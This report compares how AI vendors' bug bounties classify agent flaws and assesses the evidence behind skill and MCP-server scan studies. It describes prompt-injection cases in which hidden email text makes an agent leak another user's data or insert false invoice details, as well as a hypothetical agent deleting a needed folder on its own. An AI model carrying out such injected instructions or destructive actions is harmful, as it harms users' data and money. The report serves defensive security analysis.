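Microsoft publishes an AI "bug bar", tables that its security staff use as guidelines for sorting reports and assigning severity. OpenAI runs a security bounty, and on 25 March 2026 it added a safety bounty for abuse and safety risks that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Google pays for reports about its AI products. The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's public bounty covers the company's infrastructure and code. LangChain takes reports about its open-source frameworks through a programme that opened on 30 July 2026 and pays no bounties. OpenClaw's trust model lists common findings that the project closes without action.

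Vendors sometimes exclude findings from a bounty for reasons other than how serious they are. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) describes how Google froze its separate open-source programme in response to junk reports. The freeze did not make real flaws any less dangerous.

Four invented events show where the six vendors' policies differ:

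- Altered summary: hidden text in an email makes an assistant add a false sentence to its summary. Nothing else happens.
- Silent leak: hidden text makes the assistant send another user's private data to the attacker, without that user clicking anything.
- Approved folder: a user downloads a software project and tells a coding agent that she trusts the folder, or approves a prompt. A file in the project then causes a command to run on her computer.
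- Accidental deletion: a user asks an agent to tidy her files, and it deletes a folder she needed. No attacker is involved.

| Policy | Altered summary | Silent leak | Approved folder | Accidental deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft bug bar | A listed effect of prompt injection, with no severity beside it | Critical | Important if the attacker gains data or privileges and the approval is a form of user interaction; no rule on whether approval authorises the command | No rule |
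| OpenAI security bounty | Out of scope without a further, directly verifiable security impact | In scope if the impact is directly verifiable | No rule on approvals | No rule |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Too little; an injection must cause a harmful action or a leak | In scope if the attack is reliable | In scope if the attacker's text reliably hijacks the agent; no rule on approvals | In scope if the harm is plausible and material |
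| Google AI programme | Outside the top category, which requires a change to the victim's account or data | In scope as data exfiltration | Top category if it changes the victim's account or data with clear security impact; that wording has no condition about approval | Outside the top category, which is for attacks |
| Anthropic bounty | Out of scope as model content | No rule that names prompt injection | User's responsibility in one automatic mode; bypassing a command prompt is reportable; no rule on trusting a folder | No rule on harmful actions |
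| LangChain open-source programme | Not a vulnerability on its own | In scope only if the injection exploits a flaw in framework code | No rule on approvals; attacks needing complex user interaction are out of scope | Not a vulnerability on its own |
| OpenClaw trust model | Not a vulnerability on its own | Not a vulnerability unless the attack bypasses a policy, authentication or a sandbox | Commands run without approval by default, by design | No rule |

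### Effects on another person's data

Companies that sell finished products treat silent leaks differently from projects that publish frameworks. Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its effect on another user. The flaw is Critical if an attacker can extract that user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf with no interaction, and Important if the user must click at least once. Neither rating is automatic, because Microsoft also considers how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw.

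The mail agent is hard to rate on this scale. Its user doesn't click on the hostile email, but she does ask for last month's invoices, and the attack fails if she never uses the agent. Microsoft gives "zero click" and "one or more clicks" as examples but doesn't define whether an ordinary request counts as interaction. A reporter who writes only "zero-click" leaves out the user's request, which the rating depends on.

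Google also grades attacks by their effect on the victim. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, the most serious of its eight categories covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of qualifying attacks, an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. SecurityWeek reports top rewards of $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product and $15,000 for extracting sensitive data. Microsoft gives leaks and privileged actions the same severity, so both companies would treat the door and email attacks as vulnerabilities but might rank them differently.

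The disagreement over leaked system prompts is clearer, though it is not between these vendors. Microsoft does not consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability, whatever the method, but VulnCheck assigned a CVE identifier to such a leak in OpsTree REMS. A researcher who finds a database password in a system prompt would therefore do better to report what the password gives access to. The bug bar does cover extracting another user's input, which it rates Important if the input is confidential and Low if it is general or public.

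The altered summary can do more harm than vendors' treatment of it suggests. If the false sentence changes the account number on an invoice, the user may pay the attacker. None of the policies has a rule for this, because the agent leaks nothing and performs no action, and the user decides to pay. Microsoft reviews misleading content separately, without severity ratings, but its category for false information concerns attempts to deceive the public, which hardly fits a false line in one person's inbox summary.

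LangChain reasons that a framework cannot stop a model from being manipulated, so manipulation alone is not a flaw in the framework. It accepts prompt injection only as "the delivery mechanism" for exploiting a vulnerability in framework code. The `eval` flaw in Semantic Kernel would pass that test because the faulty code belonged to the framework. The silent leak would fail it if the mail reader and the sending tool both worked as designed. The developer who gave one agent both access to private mail and a way to send it out would then be responsible. LangChain tells developers in its documentation to assume that a model may use any permission it has.

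That division of labour is reasonable so long as the developer accepts vulnerability reports. Piao and colleagues found that many AI vendors have no channel for them, so a researcher whom the framework's maintainers correctly redirect may have nowhere to report the leak. The application is still vulnerable, but attributing the vulnerability to the framework would be a mistake.

The person who installs OpenClaw is often also its user, with no developer in between. The project supports one trust boundary for each gateway, the server that controls its agents, and expects everyone who shares a gateway to trust each other. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read every other agent's sessions, including other users' transcripts. Because the project doesn't support hostile colleagues sharing a gateway, a leak between them doesn't cross any boundary it promises.

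An attack that arrives in a stranger's email is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because the stranger was never part of the trusted team. OpenClaw nevertheless closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, authentication or a sandbox. It says users should assume the model can be manipulated, and should limit who can message it and what it can reach. This is sound advice for an operator but a weaker reason to deny a vulnerability, since a CNA could still conclude that an implicit policy bars strangers from reading the operator's files.

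### What a user's approval authorises

Microsoft and Anthropic treat user action differently in their policies. Microsoft still counts an attack as a vulnerability if it requires a click, but rates it as less severe because the click makes the attack harder. Anthropic can treat a user's choice of setting as consent. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that accepts file edits automatically, and other software on the machine may later execute the edited files. Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible and does not consider the result a vulnerability.

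Anthropic still accepts reports of attacks that bypass Claude Code's prompt for permission to run a command, although it warns that many will be duplicates while it works on a broader fix. It makes sense to distinguish these bypasses from the automatic mode, in which the agent stays within a permission that the user gave, because a bypass runs a command that the product was supposed to ask about first.

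The approved folder is an intermediate case. The user agreed to something, but whether that included the command depends on the wording of the dialogue. "Trust this folder" might mean that the agent may read the code, or that programs in the folder may run as soon as it opens. A report should therefore include the exact wording on the screen and the order of events, including whether the command ran before or after she answered. Readers need these details to tell whether the prompt failed or worked as intended.

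Approval can also cover more than a user expects. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in manual mode asks for permission before its file tools read or write outside the folder where the user started it. An approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can, and restricting such commands at the operating-system level requires a separate sandbox. An approved command that overwrites a file elsewhere on the disk therefore does not breach the folder limit, although the user may well have thought the limit applied.

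By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host machine without asking the user for approval, which the project calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Operators can turn on approvals, but the project describes these as guardrails for the operator's intent and recommends sandboxing for operators who need a strong boundary. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) could still count such a default as a vulnerability, because under the CVE rules documentation alone does not settle whether a behavior is one.

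### Harm without an attacker

In the accidental deletion, the user asked for a tidy-up and the model chose badly. No stranger's email or hostile folder was involved, so the first two parts of a boundary claim are empty, and most security policies don't cover the event.

OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacks by third parties, but it also accepts reports that one of the company's agents "performs some potentially harmful action" not otherwise listed, provided that they indicate plausible and material harm. This wording doesn't require an attacker. Accepting a report doesn't make the action a security vulnerability, since the programme exists partly for risks that fall short of one. OpenAI may move a submission between its safety and security bounties, so the bounty a report is submitted to doesn't determine how the company classifies it.

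OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. Under its standard, getting the model to use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine does not demonstrate safety or abuse impact. The company sometimes runs private campaigns on particular jailbreak risks, such as biological harm.

Vendors keep such problems apart partly because the remedies differ. The rules of OpenAI's security bounty state that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that someone can fix directly. In 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguished a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent to a feature and needs protections against misuse at scale. When Google set up its AI programme, it acknowledged that its handling of AI-related abuse had sometimes confused researchers. A single panel now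 considers rewards for both security vulnerabilities and abuse risks.

The accidental deletion fits neither of Google's definitions well, as nobody exploited a loophole or misused a feature. It may also be difficult to report even to OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* describes rewards of up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues that come with clear steps for fixing them. A deletion that happens once in a few hundred tidy-ups could destroy somebody's work and still be very hard to present that way. (A minimum success rate of 50% applies to hijacking by third parties.)

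Framework developers usually treat mistakes and attacks as one engineering problem. LangChain has written that a model's output can become unsafe "naturally or maliciously", and its documentation recommends the same precautions for both. A database agent that only needs to look things up should have read-only credentials, which would stop it from dropping a table whether the cause was an attack or its own mistake. But if a developer gave the agent write access and it dropped a table, LangChain would not count that as a vulnerability in the framework.

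A security boundary can be crossed without an outside attacker if the vendor promises to restrain the model itself. In May, OpenClaw (2026) published an advisory about a guard meant to limit which settings the agent could change. Only the owner could reach the vulnerable entry point, which would normally count against a high severity rating. The project kept the rating at high because, under its security model, the AI model is untrusted, and it described the guard as the explicit boundary between the model and the operator.

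Whether the accidental deletion crossed a security boundary depends on whether the folder was off limits. If the user had confined the agent to her downloads and it found a way to delete her photographs, the mechanism meant to confine it failed, and a researcher could report that failure. If the agent had permission to delete the photographs, she is harmed just as much, but the evidence suggests poor judgement by the model or overly broad permissions.

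### Can a vendor define its problems away?

A vendor that defines its own security boundary can reduce the number of findings that count as vulnerabilities by changing its documentation. Critics can point to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code as an example. An earlier version described write operations as "strictly confined to the project scope, creating a clear security boundary", while the current version calls the limit a permission prompt. A researcher who got an approved command to write outside the project could once have reported that as a breach of the stated boundary, but it is now documented behaviour.

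OpenClaw's statements have shifted further. In May 2026, OpenClaw declared on its trust page that "Nothing is out of scope" for its security programme, and listed denying commands outside an approved list as a default. Its later trust model includes a long list of findings that the project closes, and lets commands run without approval by default. LangChain moved risky components into a separate package, which it announced in a post titled *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental*. Its February 2026 disclosure policy puts that package out of scope.

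The argument for stated boundaries is that people install agents to run commands, send messages and change files, so a reviewer who counts each dangerous capability as a flaw will report the product's main features. OpenClaw's trust model lists such misreadings, including treating every function that evaluates JavaScript as a vulnerability and treating a shell command that the operator types on her own machine as remote injection. These reports may describe the code correctly, but they don't identify anyone who gained something they shouldn't have.

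Some revisions also make the documentation more accurate. If an approved shell command could always write outside the project folder, Anthropic's older sentence gave users false confidence, and replacing it helped them. Vendors can also expand the boundary to include more kinds of findings. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes how researcher Johann Rehberger used prompt injection to make Claude upload private data to his own Anthropic account, and reports that Anthropic now treats such vulnerabilities as reportable. Anthropic also pays $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to document a security risk, so it can reward a useful finding that doesn't lead to a code change.

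A vendor's scope does not bind everyone else. OSV's *LangChain Experimental vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2026) records a flaw that received a CVE identifier even though LangChain had excluded the affected package from its scope. An attacker could bypass the fix for an older vulnerability by using Python attributes that the code failed to prohibit.

The objection is strongest when the boundary excludes the product's normal use. A mail agent has to read email from strangers. If its vendor declares every attack that arrives by email out of scope, the vendor is promising users very little protection, however early it published the rule. The objection is much weaker when the boundary excludes attacks by people who can already edit the agent's configuration. A rule published before a researcher reports an attack is also better evidence of what users could expect than one the vendor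 added while responding to the report, so researchers should save the version of the documentation that was current when they ran the test.

Under Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000, at least 30 days after the fix. These reports will show outsiders what Google accepts as a serious crossing. The change does not cover rejected reports, which would be the best evidence of a boundary that is too narrow.

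### The Erlang criteria, written in advance

The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of programming languages that includes Erlang, Elixir and Gleam, is a CNA and publishes the criteria by which it assigns identifiers. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation requires all four of these conditions:

1. The issue exists in publicly released software.
2. An outside attacker can realistically trigger it.
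3. It harms confidentiality, integrity or availability.
4. It violates a security property that the system is designed to enforce.

A checklist adds practical questions, such as whether the flaw affects users who follow documented practices and whether changing the product itself could fix it. Under these criteria, a function that crashes on invalid input is a bug, and it becomes a vulnerability if someone on the other side of a trust boundary can cause the crash.

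The criteria also let developers mark part of the boundary in the code. In Elixir, `@moduledoc false` marks a module as internal, so other programs must not call it directly. If exploiting a flaw requires such a call, the foundation does not count it as a vulnerability. Researchers can check for the marker before reporting a flaw, and it means the same thing in every Elixir package.

Marking dangerous code as internal brings it under the exclusion only if outsiders have no route to it. If a public function passes an outsider's input to an internal one, the flaw can still qualify, because the attacker doesn't need to call the internal function directly.

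The fourth condition is more restrictive than the CVE rules, which also recognise implicit policies. The difference may seldom matter for an ordinary library, but it can for an agent. If developers never designed an agent to withstand hostile email, it could forward a bank statement to a stranger in response to such an email without violating any property it was "designed to enforce".

An agent framework's boundary would also have to list the functions that the model may call and, for each one, the arguments that it may choose. Elixir's label doesn't cover this because it marks only what other programmers may call. In an agent, the model chooses calls too, and a stranger may have influenced its choice. Semantic Kernel's file-download function, for example, was meant for programmers and not for the model.

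## What code scanning can and cannot establish

A scanner reads a program's code, usually without running it, and reports the places that match its rules. Scanning takes little enough effort to cover a whole marketplace, so most large counts of "vulnerable" agents come from it. A scan can establish that a risky pattern is present and can sometimes give good evidence that an attacker's input reaches it, but it can't establish whether anyone has crossed a security boundary.

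### Matching patterns

The simplest scanners search text. The rule `eval\(` matches every place where `eval` comes directly before an opening bracket, and would find the risky line in the hypothetical mail agent almost instantly. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied similar rules to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task. One rule matches any download that goes straight into a command shell. Another matches `os.environ`, which Python programs use to read environment variables, so it flags ordinary programs reading their own settings as well as malware stealing passwords.

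A match shows that the scanned version contains the risky pattern, but not that the line ever runs. Two of the false alarms that Liu and colleagues examined were code examples in documentation.

Text search is also bad at finding missing checks, because there is no suspicious line to match. In *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* (dated 2025), Christopher Lusk describes an audit he did largely by reading the frameworks' source. Most of the bugs he found were checks that protected one route into the program but not a parallel one. For example, a visual editor might reject a dangerous web address while the server behind it accepts the same address from anyone who skips the editor. Lusk reports filing 18 advisories, of which maintainers had patched six and closed two as intended or disputed.

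### Following data to a dangerous call

Taint analysis looks for a route through the code instead of a single line. It works like this:

1. An analyst lists the sources, where outside data enters, and the sinks, which are functions that can do harm with the wrong input.
2. The tool builds a graph of how values move between variables and functions.
3. It marks the data at each source as tainted and follows the mark through the graph.
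4. The mark stops at a sanitiser, which is code that makes the data safe, for example by escaping characters that have a special meaning in a command shell.
5. If the mark reaches a sink, the tool reports the path.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents such an analysis for MCP servers, built on the code analysis engine CodeQL. The sources are the arguments of each tool a server offers. The sinks are 93 JavaScript and TypeScript functions and 274 Python functions that run commands, fetch web addresses or handle files.

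A reported data-flow path is better evidence than a text match, because the analysis excludes an `eval` that only ever receives a fixed string. But the path supports a claim of reachability only if the analyst chose the right sources. Listing tool arguments as sources assumes that an attacker can influence them. If the tool is off by default, or only the owner can send the agent anything, an attacker can't use the path even though it exists in the code.

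### The model in the middle of the path

To follow data through a function, a taint tool needs a summary of which inputs affect the output. It normally gets this summary from the function's code or from a library of known functions. Neither source is available for a call to a language model, like the one between the email and `eval` in the mail agent.

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that CodeQL and Semgrep, another widely used scanner, treat the model's reply as opaque, so they stop tracing data at the call to the model and miss the flaw. An analyst can instead set the tool to treat every reply as tainted. That would catch the flaw in the mail agent, but it would also flag a program whose model reduces a product review to a score from 1 to 5, which cannot carry a command. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes further complications. An agent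 may use untrusted text only to choose its next tool, or may store the text and reuse it in a later session.

Xu and colleagues tried to supply the missing summary of how data passes through a model call. They collected 8,119 pairs from real Python applications, each consisting of a value inserted into a prompt and the model's output. They sorted the pairs by how much of the value survived (copied, paraphrased, summarised, reduced to a signal such as a score, or absent) and by whether the output was prose, structured data or something executable. A taint tool can use the resulting 25 labels to decide whether to keep tracking the value after the call.

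The method had an F1 score of 81.7%. F1 combines precision (the share of reports that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found). The best rival method scored 62.8%, and treating every reply as tainted scored 47.5%. With the labels, the tool also flagged the vulnerable code for six OpenClaw flaws and cleared the patched versions.

The label "absent" may not hold under attack, though, because Xu and colleagues generated the outputs from plausible everyday values. A model that normally ignores a piece of text may stop ignoring it when the text contains instructions. For the mail agent, the labels could show that an email is likely to influence the expression, but the researcher would still have to send her nonsense word to find out whether it does.

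### Asking a model to read the code

A language model can also scan the code. It receives the code and any written instructions, and returns a verdict for each type of problem. This is most useful for skills, whose dangerous part may be an English sentence. Liu and colleagues found that the general code scanners Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk Code detected none of the prompt injection patterns in 100 skills, while their own system detected 78.6%.

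The verdict is a model's informed judgment that a risky pattern is present. The model reads the code without tracking values through it, and a second run may give a different verdict. Liu and colleagues ran their classifier three times and got identical verdicts for 94.5% of skills. When they reworded the prompt, agreement fell to 91.0%.

Adding a language model to a code scanner doesn't always make it more accurate. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports that Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. With its optional language model analyser turned on, running a small local model, it caught 68 and wrongly flagged 40.

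### The 26.1% headline

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (January 2026) is the most detailed example of what these methods produce at scale. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, very short entries, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132.

Text patterns and LLM-Guard, an open-source package that checks text for planted instructions and exposed passwords among other things, picked out 12,847 candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each candidate in full. The researchers accepted a problem if the model's confidence was at least 0.6, but required 0.8 before letting it overrule a pattern match. They ended with 8,126 flagged skills, or 26.1%, in four categories that overlap:

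| Category | Examples of its patterns | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Sending data to outside addresses, harvesting environment variables | 4,133 | 13.3% |
| Privilege escalation | Excessive permissions, administrator commands, reading credentials | 3,671 | 11.8% |
| Supply chain | Dependencies without a fixed version, obfuscated code | 2,296 | 7.4% |
| Prompt injection | Hidden instructions, commands to ignore the user | 209 | 0.7% |

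To measure accuracy, two security researchers labelled 200 skills without seeing the scanner's results, and settled disagreements with the help of a third researcher. They judged 63 vulnerable and 137 benign. Static patterns alone had a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 91.2%. The hybrid method, which adds the language model's verdict, raised precision to 86.7% but lowered recall to 82.5%.

The hybrid method flagged 60 skills, 52 of them correctly, and missed 11 real cases. The percentages for static patterns imply about 80 flags, about 23 of them wrong, and five or six missed cases. Adding the model therefore removed about 15 false alarms but missed five or six more real cases. That tradeoff suits a reviewer with a long queue better than a marketplace trying to keep malware out.

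The accuracy figures are less certain than they look. Liu and colleagues give a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points for the precision, which would be right for a sample of 200 skills. But precision is calculated from only the 60 skills that the scanner flagged, and the usual calculation for 52 out of 60 gives a range of roughly 76% to 93%.

The 200 skills also differ from the marketplaces because the researchers included extra flagged skills. Of the 200, 37 contained prompt injection, whereas the full scan flagged only 0.7% of skills for it. The reported precision for that category implies three or four false alarms among the other 163 skills, or about 2%. At that rate, the full scan would have produced around 600 false alarms, but it flagged only 209 skills in that category in total. The sample's false alarm rate therefore can't hold across the marketplaces, at least for prompt injection.

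### Would they count as confirmed vulnerabilities?

Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and dangerous patterns alike, and advise readers to interpret the 26.1% as "patterns warranting review". None of the 14 patterns requires evidence that an attacker can cross a security boundary, so a match alone does not establish that the code is exploitable.

Almost half of the flagged skills have only low-severity patterns, such as a dependency without a fixed version. To exploit that, an attacker would first have to get a malicious version of the dependency published. A deliberately malicious skill, by contrast, is itself the attack, so its author doesn't need a flaw to exploit.

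Two samples of real code in the paper show that matching a pattern does not establish a vulnerability. The category "external data transmission" covers scripts that send data to hardcoded addresses without the user's consent, but its sample posts monitoring alerts to an address taken from a configuration setting. The sample for "credential access" reads tokens for an API portal and a Google account, which a skill that works with those services would have to do. Either skill might be doing what its user installed it to do.

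The validation can't show how often a flagged skill is exploitable, because the people who labelled the 200 skills used the same 14 pattern definitions as the scanner. The 86.7% precision is the share of the scanner's flags that they confirmed by reading the skills. Somebody would have to attack a sample of flagged skills to learn how many are exploitable.

In an appendix, the researchers report a small runtime test of 25 high-confidence skills in isolated containers. Eighteen behaved maliciously as predicted, four were inconclusive and three were legitimate. But in the ethics statement, the researchers say they did not execute potentially malicious skills, and in another appendix they leave such a test to future work. Until they resolve that contradiction, the 72% confirmation rate should carry little weight. Even if the rate is right, it applies to the most suspicious skills and not to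 the other 8,101.

### When researchers attack the candidates

Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 open-source repositories of MCP servers for suspicious code paths, then tried to exploit them. For each path, a language model wrote prompts intended to make a test agent call the vulnerable tool. Hooks on the dangerous functions recorded the inputs they received, and the system used that record to revise the prompt. A finding counted only if the agent chose the intended tool, the attacker's value reached the function and the run produced an observable effect.

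Sun and colleagues found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had CVE identifiers when the paper appeared. In a server called context-sync, static analysis identified the correct path, but the exploit took eight rounds because the agent kept escaping the quotation marks and semicolons that the injected command needed. They also allow the attacker to be the person typing into the chat, so whether each exploit crosses a security boundary depends on who could have supplied the prompt.

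That is one vulnerability for every 376 repositories, but it isn't an estimate of how common vulnerabilities are, because the system covers only three types of flaw and can only attack servers that start up in isolation.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) extracted 2,388 chains of tool calls that might carry an attacker's data to a dangerous function in 20 open-source agent applications. It found prompts that reliably drove the agent through 2,213 of them, and confirmed 365 distinct, reproducible vulnerabilities. Several chains can end in the same flaw, so the ratio of vulnerabilities to extracted chains, 15%, is not the share of chains that were confirmed as exploitable.

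*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills, gives a cleaner comparison. It began with 25,187 skills from skills.rest, selected 814 by static analysis, and confirmed 21 as malicious after running them in a sandbox. Those 21 are 2.6% of the candidates and about one in 1,200 of all the skills. Liu and colleagues, who drew most of their sample from the same marketplace, had put 5.2% of skills in a tier described as strongly suggesting malicious intent. The two studies used different rules, and a sandbox can miss a skill that waits for a particular trigger, but those differences would have to be very large to explain a gap of about sixtyfold.

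A clean scan shows only that none of the scanner's rules matched, so running the code can also expose what the scan missed. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) examines Python code that an automated attacker exploited at run time even though neither Bandit nor Semgrep had flagged it.

### Why rare flaws make scanners look worse

A scanner's precision depends on how common the problem is among the things it scans. If p is the share of products with the problem, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, meaning the share of sound products that the scanner wrongly flags, then:

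precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Take the recall of 82.5% from *Agent Skills in the Wild* and an illustrative false-positive rate of 5%, and scan 10,000 products:

| | 20% have the problem | 1% have the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Products with the problem | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,650 | about 83 |
| Sound products wrongly flagged | 400 | 495 |
| Precision | about 80% | about 14% |

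The scanner is equally good in both columns. With the false-positive rate that Liu and colleagues measured (8 out of 137, or 5.8%), precision at 1% prevalence would be about 12%. For four in five of its flags to be correct at that prevalence, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one sound product in 500.

A scanner's precision depends on how common malicious items are, and researchers often test scanners on sets where half the items are malicious. Cisco's skill scanner had a precision of 69% on the 140 skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, 80 of which were malicious. If its error rates stayed the same but only one skill in a hundred were malicious, fewer than 2% of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

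Some scanners flag benign servers about as often as vulnerable ones, so their flags are almost uninformative at any prevalence. Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with two other tools on 130 vulnerable MCP servers and 130 benign ones. Cisco's MCP scanner flagged 27% of the vulnerable servers and 25% of the benign ones. MCPSafetyScanner flagged 36% and 43%, so a flag from it made a vulnerability slightly less likely. The test favoured VIPER-MCP, because it had found the flaws in 67 of the vulnerable servers itself and because the test covered only some of the problems that the other tools look for. VIPER-MCP had no false alarms, but zero out of 130 is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The observed effects support its 106 findings much better than this result does.

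The same arithmetic applies to reported prevalence figures. A scanner with a false-positive rate of 5% will flag 5% of a marketplace that has no vulnerabilities. If q is the share of the marketplace that the scanner flags, f is its false-positive rate and r is the share of real vulnerabilities it catches, the corrected estimate is (q − f) / (r − f). Liu and colleagues made this correction and got 26.5%, close to their original figure because false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. The correction can't fix a loose definition of a vulnerability or error rates measured on an unrepresentative sample.

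A study that combines several scanners must also choose how to count skills that only some of them flag. *Context Matters* (2026) reports rates for the marketplace Skills.sh that count a skill as malicious if at least one scanner flags it, so adding a scanner can raise the total but never lower it. This choice matters because scanners often disagree. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skill listings in OpenClaw's registry. The scanner based on a language model labelled 22,862 listings "suspicious" and only one "malicious", so a headline figure that merged the two labels would consist almost entirely of "suspicious" listings. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) similarly found that 81.9% of flags came from a single scanner.

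Live testing still requires a definition of a vulnerability. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found an authentication weakness on 380 of 414 internet-facing MCP servers (92%) and reported 68 vulnerabilities. The 92% is the share of servers with a weakness, not a count of vulnerabilities.

### Firmis's 34 "confirmed threats"

The security vendor Firmis offers its scanner as a solution to this noise. Firmis' *9 Verified Exploit Chains Across 8 Agent Frameworks* (2026) describes a scan of 56 open-source repositories that produced 3,972 raw findings, which the company reduced to 34 "confirmed threats" and nine "verified" exploit chains.

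Firmis defines a chain as at least two linked steps, one that gains access to something such as a password and one that sends it out or stores it. The steps must be reachable in the same execution context. The company says it "traced every finding forward and backward through the execution graph". This tracing is static analysis, and the post doesn't describe anyone running an exploit or give an affected version or proof of concept. "Verified" therefore means that the software found a connection between two pieces of code.

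Some of the connections are weak. For Cline, a coding agent, the chain consists of code that writes environment variables to a log and tools that can read the log. Firmis lists the impact as exfiltration, but neither step sends data anywhere. For Flowise, a visual tool for building agents, the chain joins a component that runs custom code to components that send email. Running custom code and sending email are both intended features, and the post doesn't establish that an outsider can supply the input that starts the chain.

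The strongest item is Firmis's claim that three frameworks give agents access to the Docker socket, through which a program can start new containers. An agent with that access can take over the host by starting a privileged container, which is a well-documented technique. It is still unclear whether the frameworks expose the socket by default and whether a stranger can steer the agent.

Firmis says it submitted all its findings to maintainers before publication, but doesn't report their responses. It also doesn't indicate that anyone checked a sample of the 3,938 findings it set aside. Cutting a list by 99% saves a security team time only if the discarded findings are harmless. On the published evidence, the nine chains are risk patterns with a claimed data path, and some may turn out to be vulnerabilities.

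### What a scan report has to state

A reader can judge a scan if the report names the rule that matched, the version scanned, the data path, the sample that people checked by hand and the error rate they found. For the mail agent, an adequate entry might read:

> Rule `python-eval` 1.4 matched the search tool in release 2.3.1 with default settings. The model's filter expression reaches `eval` unchecked. Incoming mail enters the same prompt, but we have not tested whether it can change the expression. The rule matched 400 times across all projects. We read 50 of those matches, chosen at random, and found an unchecked path in 31.

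The reader can calculate from the last two sentences that the rule's precision is around 62%, though with a sample of 50 it could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 74%. The sentences don't show how many cases the scanner missed. Estimating that requires reading code the scanner did not flag, and a lot of it if the flaws are rare. Even if a reviewer finds no flaws in 100 randomly chosen unflagged projects, about 3% of all unflagged projects could still be vulnerable.

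A prevalence claim needs the same details, plus the population and the date. A fair summary of what Liu and colleagues measured is "In December 2025, 26.1% of 31,132 public skills matched at least one of 14 risk patterns," not "A quarter of agent skills are vulnerable."

*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) publishes a scan of its own library of research skills. It reports that 16 skills failed to get a "safe" rating and 11 had at least one critical finding, and warns that the counts "are not a vulnerability census". A public triage document explains that three of the rules wrongly flag any skill that reads its own API key and calls its own service. The maintainers did not apply that explanation to a fourth rule, which has "exfiltration" in its name, because one of its findings had been genuine and they had already fixed it.

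## What a working exploit must demonstrate

The sample scan report on `python-eval` left unchecked 31 paths found by reading code. To confirm that one of them is a vulnerability, a researcher usually attacks the product and records what happens. An exploit is stronger evidence than a scan, but it can succeed for reasons unrelated to the product, such as a setting the researcher changed or a password she already had.

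### The parts of a demonstration

A convincing demonstration has seven parts, and each one rules out a particular mistake:

| Part | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| An unmodified, released version | The product has the flaw, when only the researcher's edited copy has it |
| A supported configuration | Ordinary users are at risk, when only someone who ignored the manual would be |
| An attacker limited to the stated access | A stranger can do this, when the test relied on the owner's account or keyboard |
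| An observable effect | The attack worked, when the model merely replied that it had |
| A control run without the malicious input | The input caused the effect, when the agent would have done the same thing anyway |
| Affected and fixed versions | Every user is at risk, or every user who has upgraded is safe |
| Reproduction by a second party | The product behaves this way, when the result depended on one person's machine |

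For agents, evidence of the observable effect has to come from outside the model, because a model can reply that it has forwarded a bank statement without ever having called the sending tool. The statement arriving in the attacker's inbox would be enough.

For the control run, the researcher repeats the test and changes only the malicious part. A simple example comes from a flaw in how LangGraph, a framework for building agents, searches conversations stored in the Redis database. GitHub's *RediSearch Query Injection in @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (2026) shows two searches of the same user's conversation, one with an ordinary filter and one with a hostile one. The ordinary search should return only that conversation, while the hostile search returns every user's conversations. With the hypothetical mail agent, the control would be the same email without the planted instruction.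 Because a model's behavior varies from run to run, the researcher would need to send each version several times.

Unsupported configurations can produce convincing but false demonstrations. After the disclosure of a 2025 flaw in React, a library for building websites, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, a page by the people who found the flaw, warned that many circulating proofs of concept were not genuine. These worked only if the website's developer had deliberately let visitors call dangerous functions, such as one that starts programs. A researcher could make the same mistake with an agent by adding a shell tool to her test set-up and then reporting that the agent runs shell commands. Repeating the attack on the fixed version would probably reveal the error, because the tool she added would still work.

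Some projects now ask for most of these parts. OpenClaw gives priority to reports that name the exact file, function and lines, state the tested version and include a reproducible proof of concept. Reporters must also tie the impact to the project's documented trust boundaries and explain why none of its exclusions applies. It accepts tests against the latest development code as well as the latest release. Testing development code lets maintainers fix a flaw before it ships, but a flaw found only there doesn't yet affect people who installed a release.

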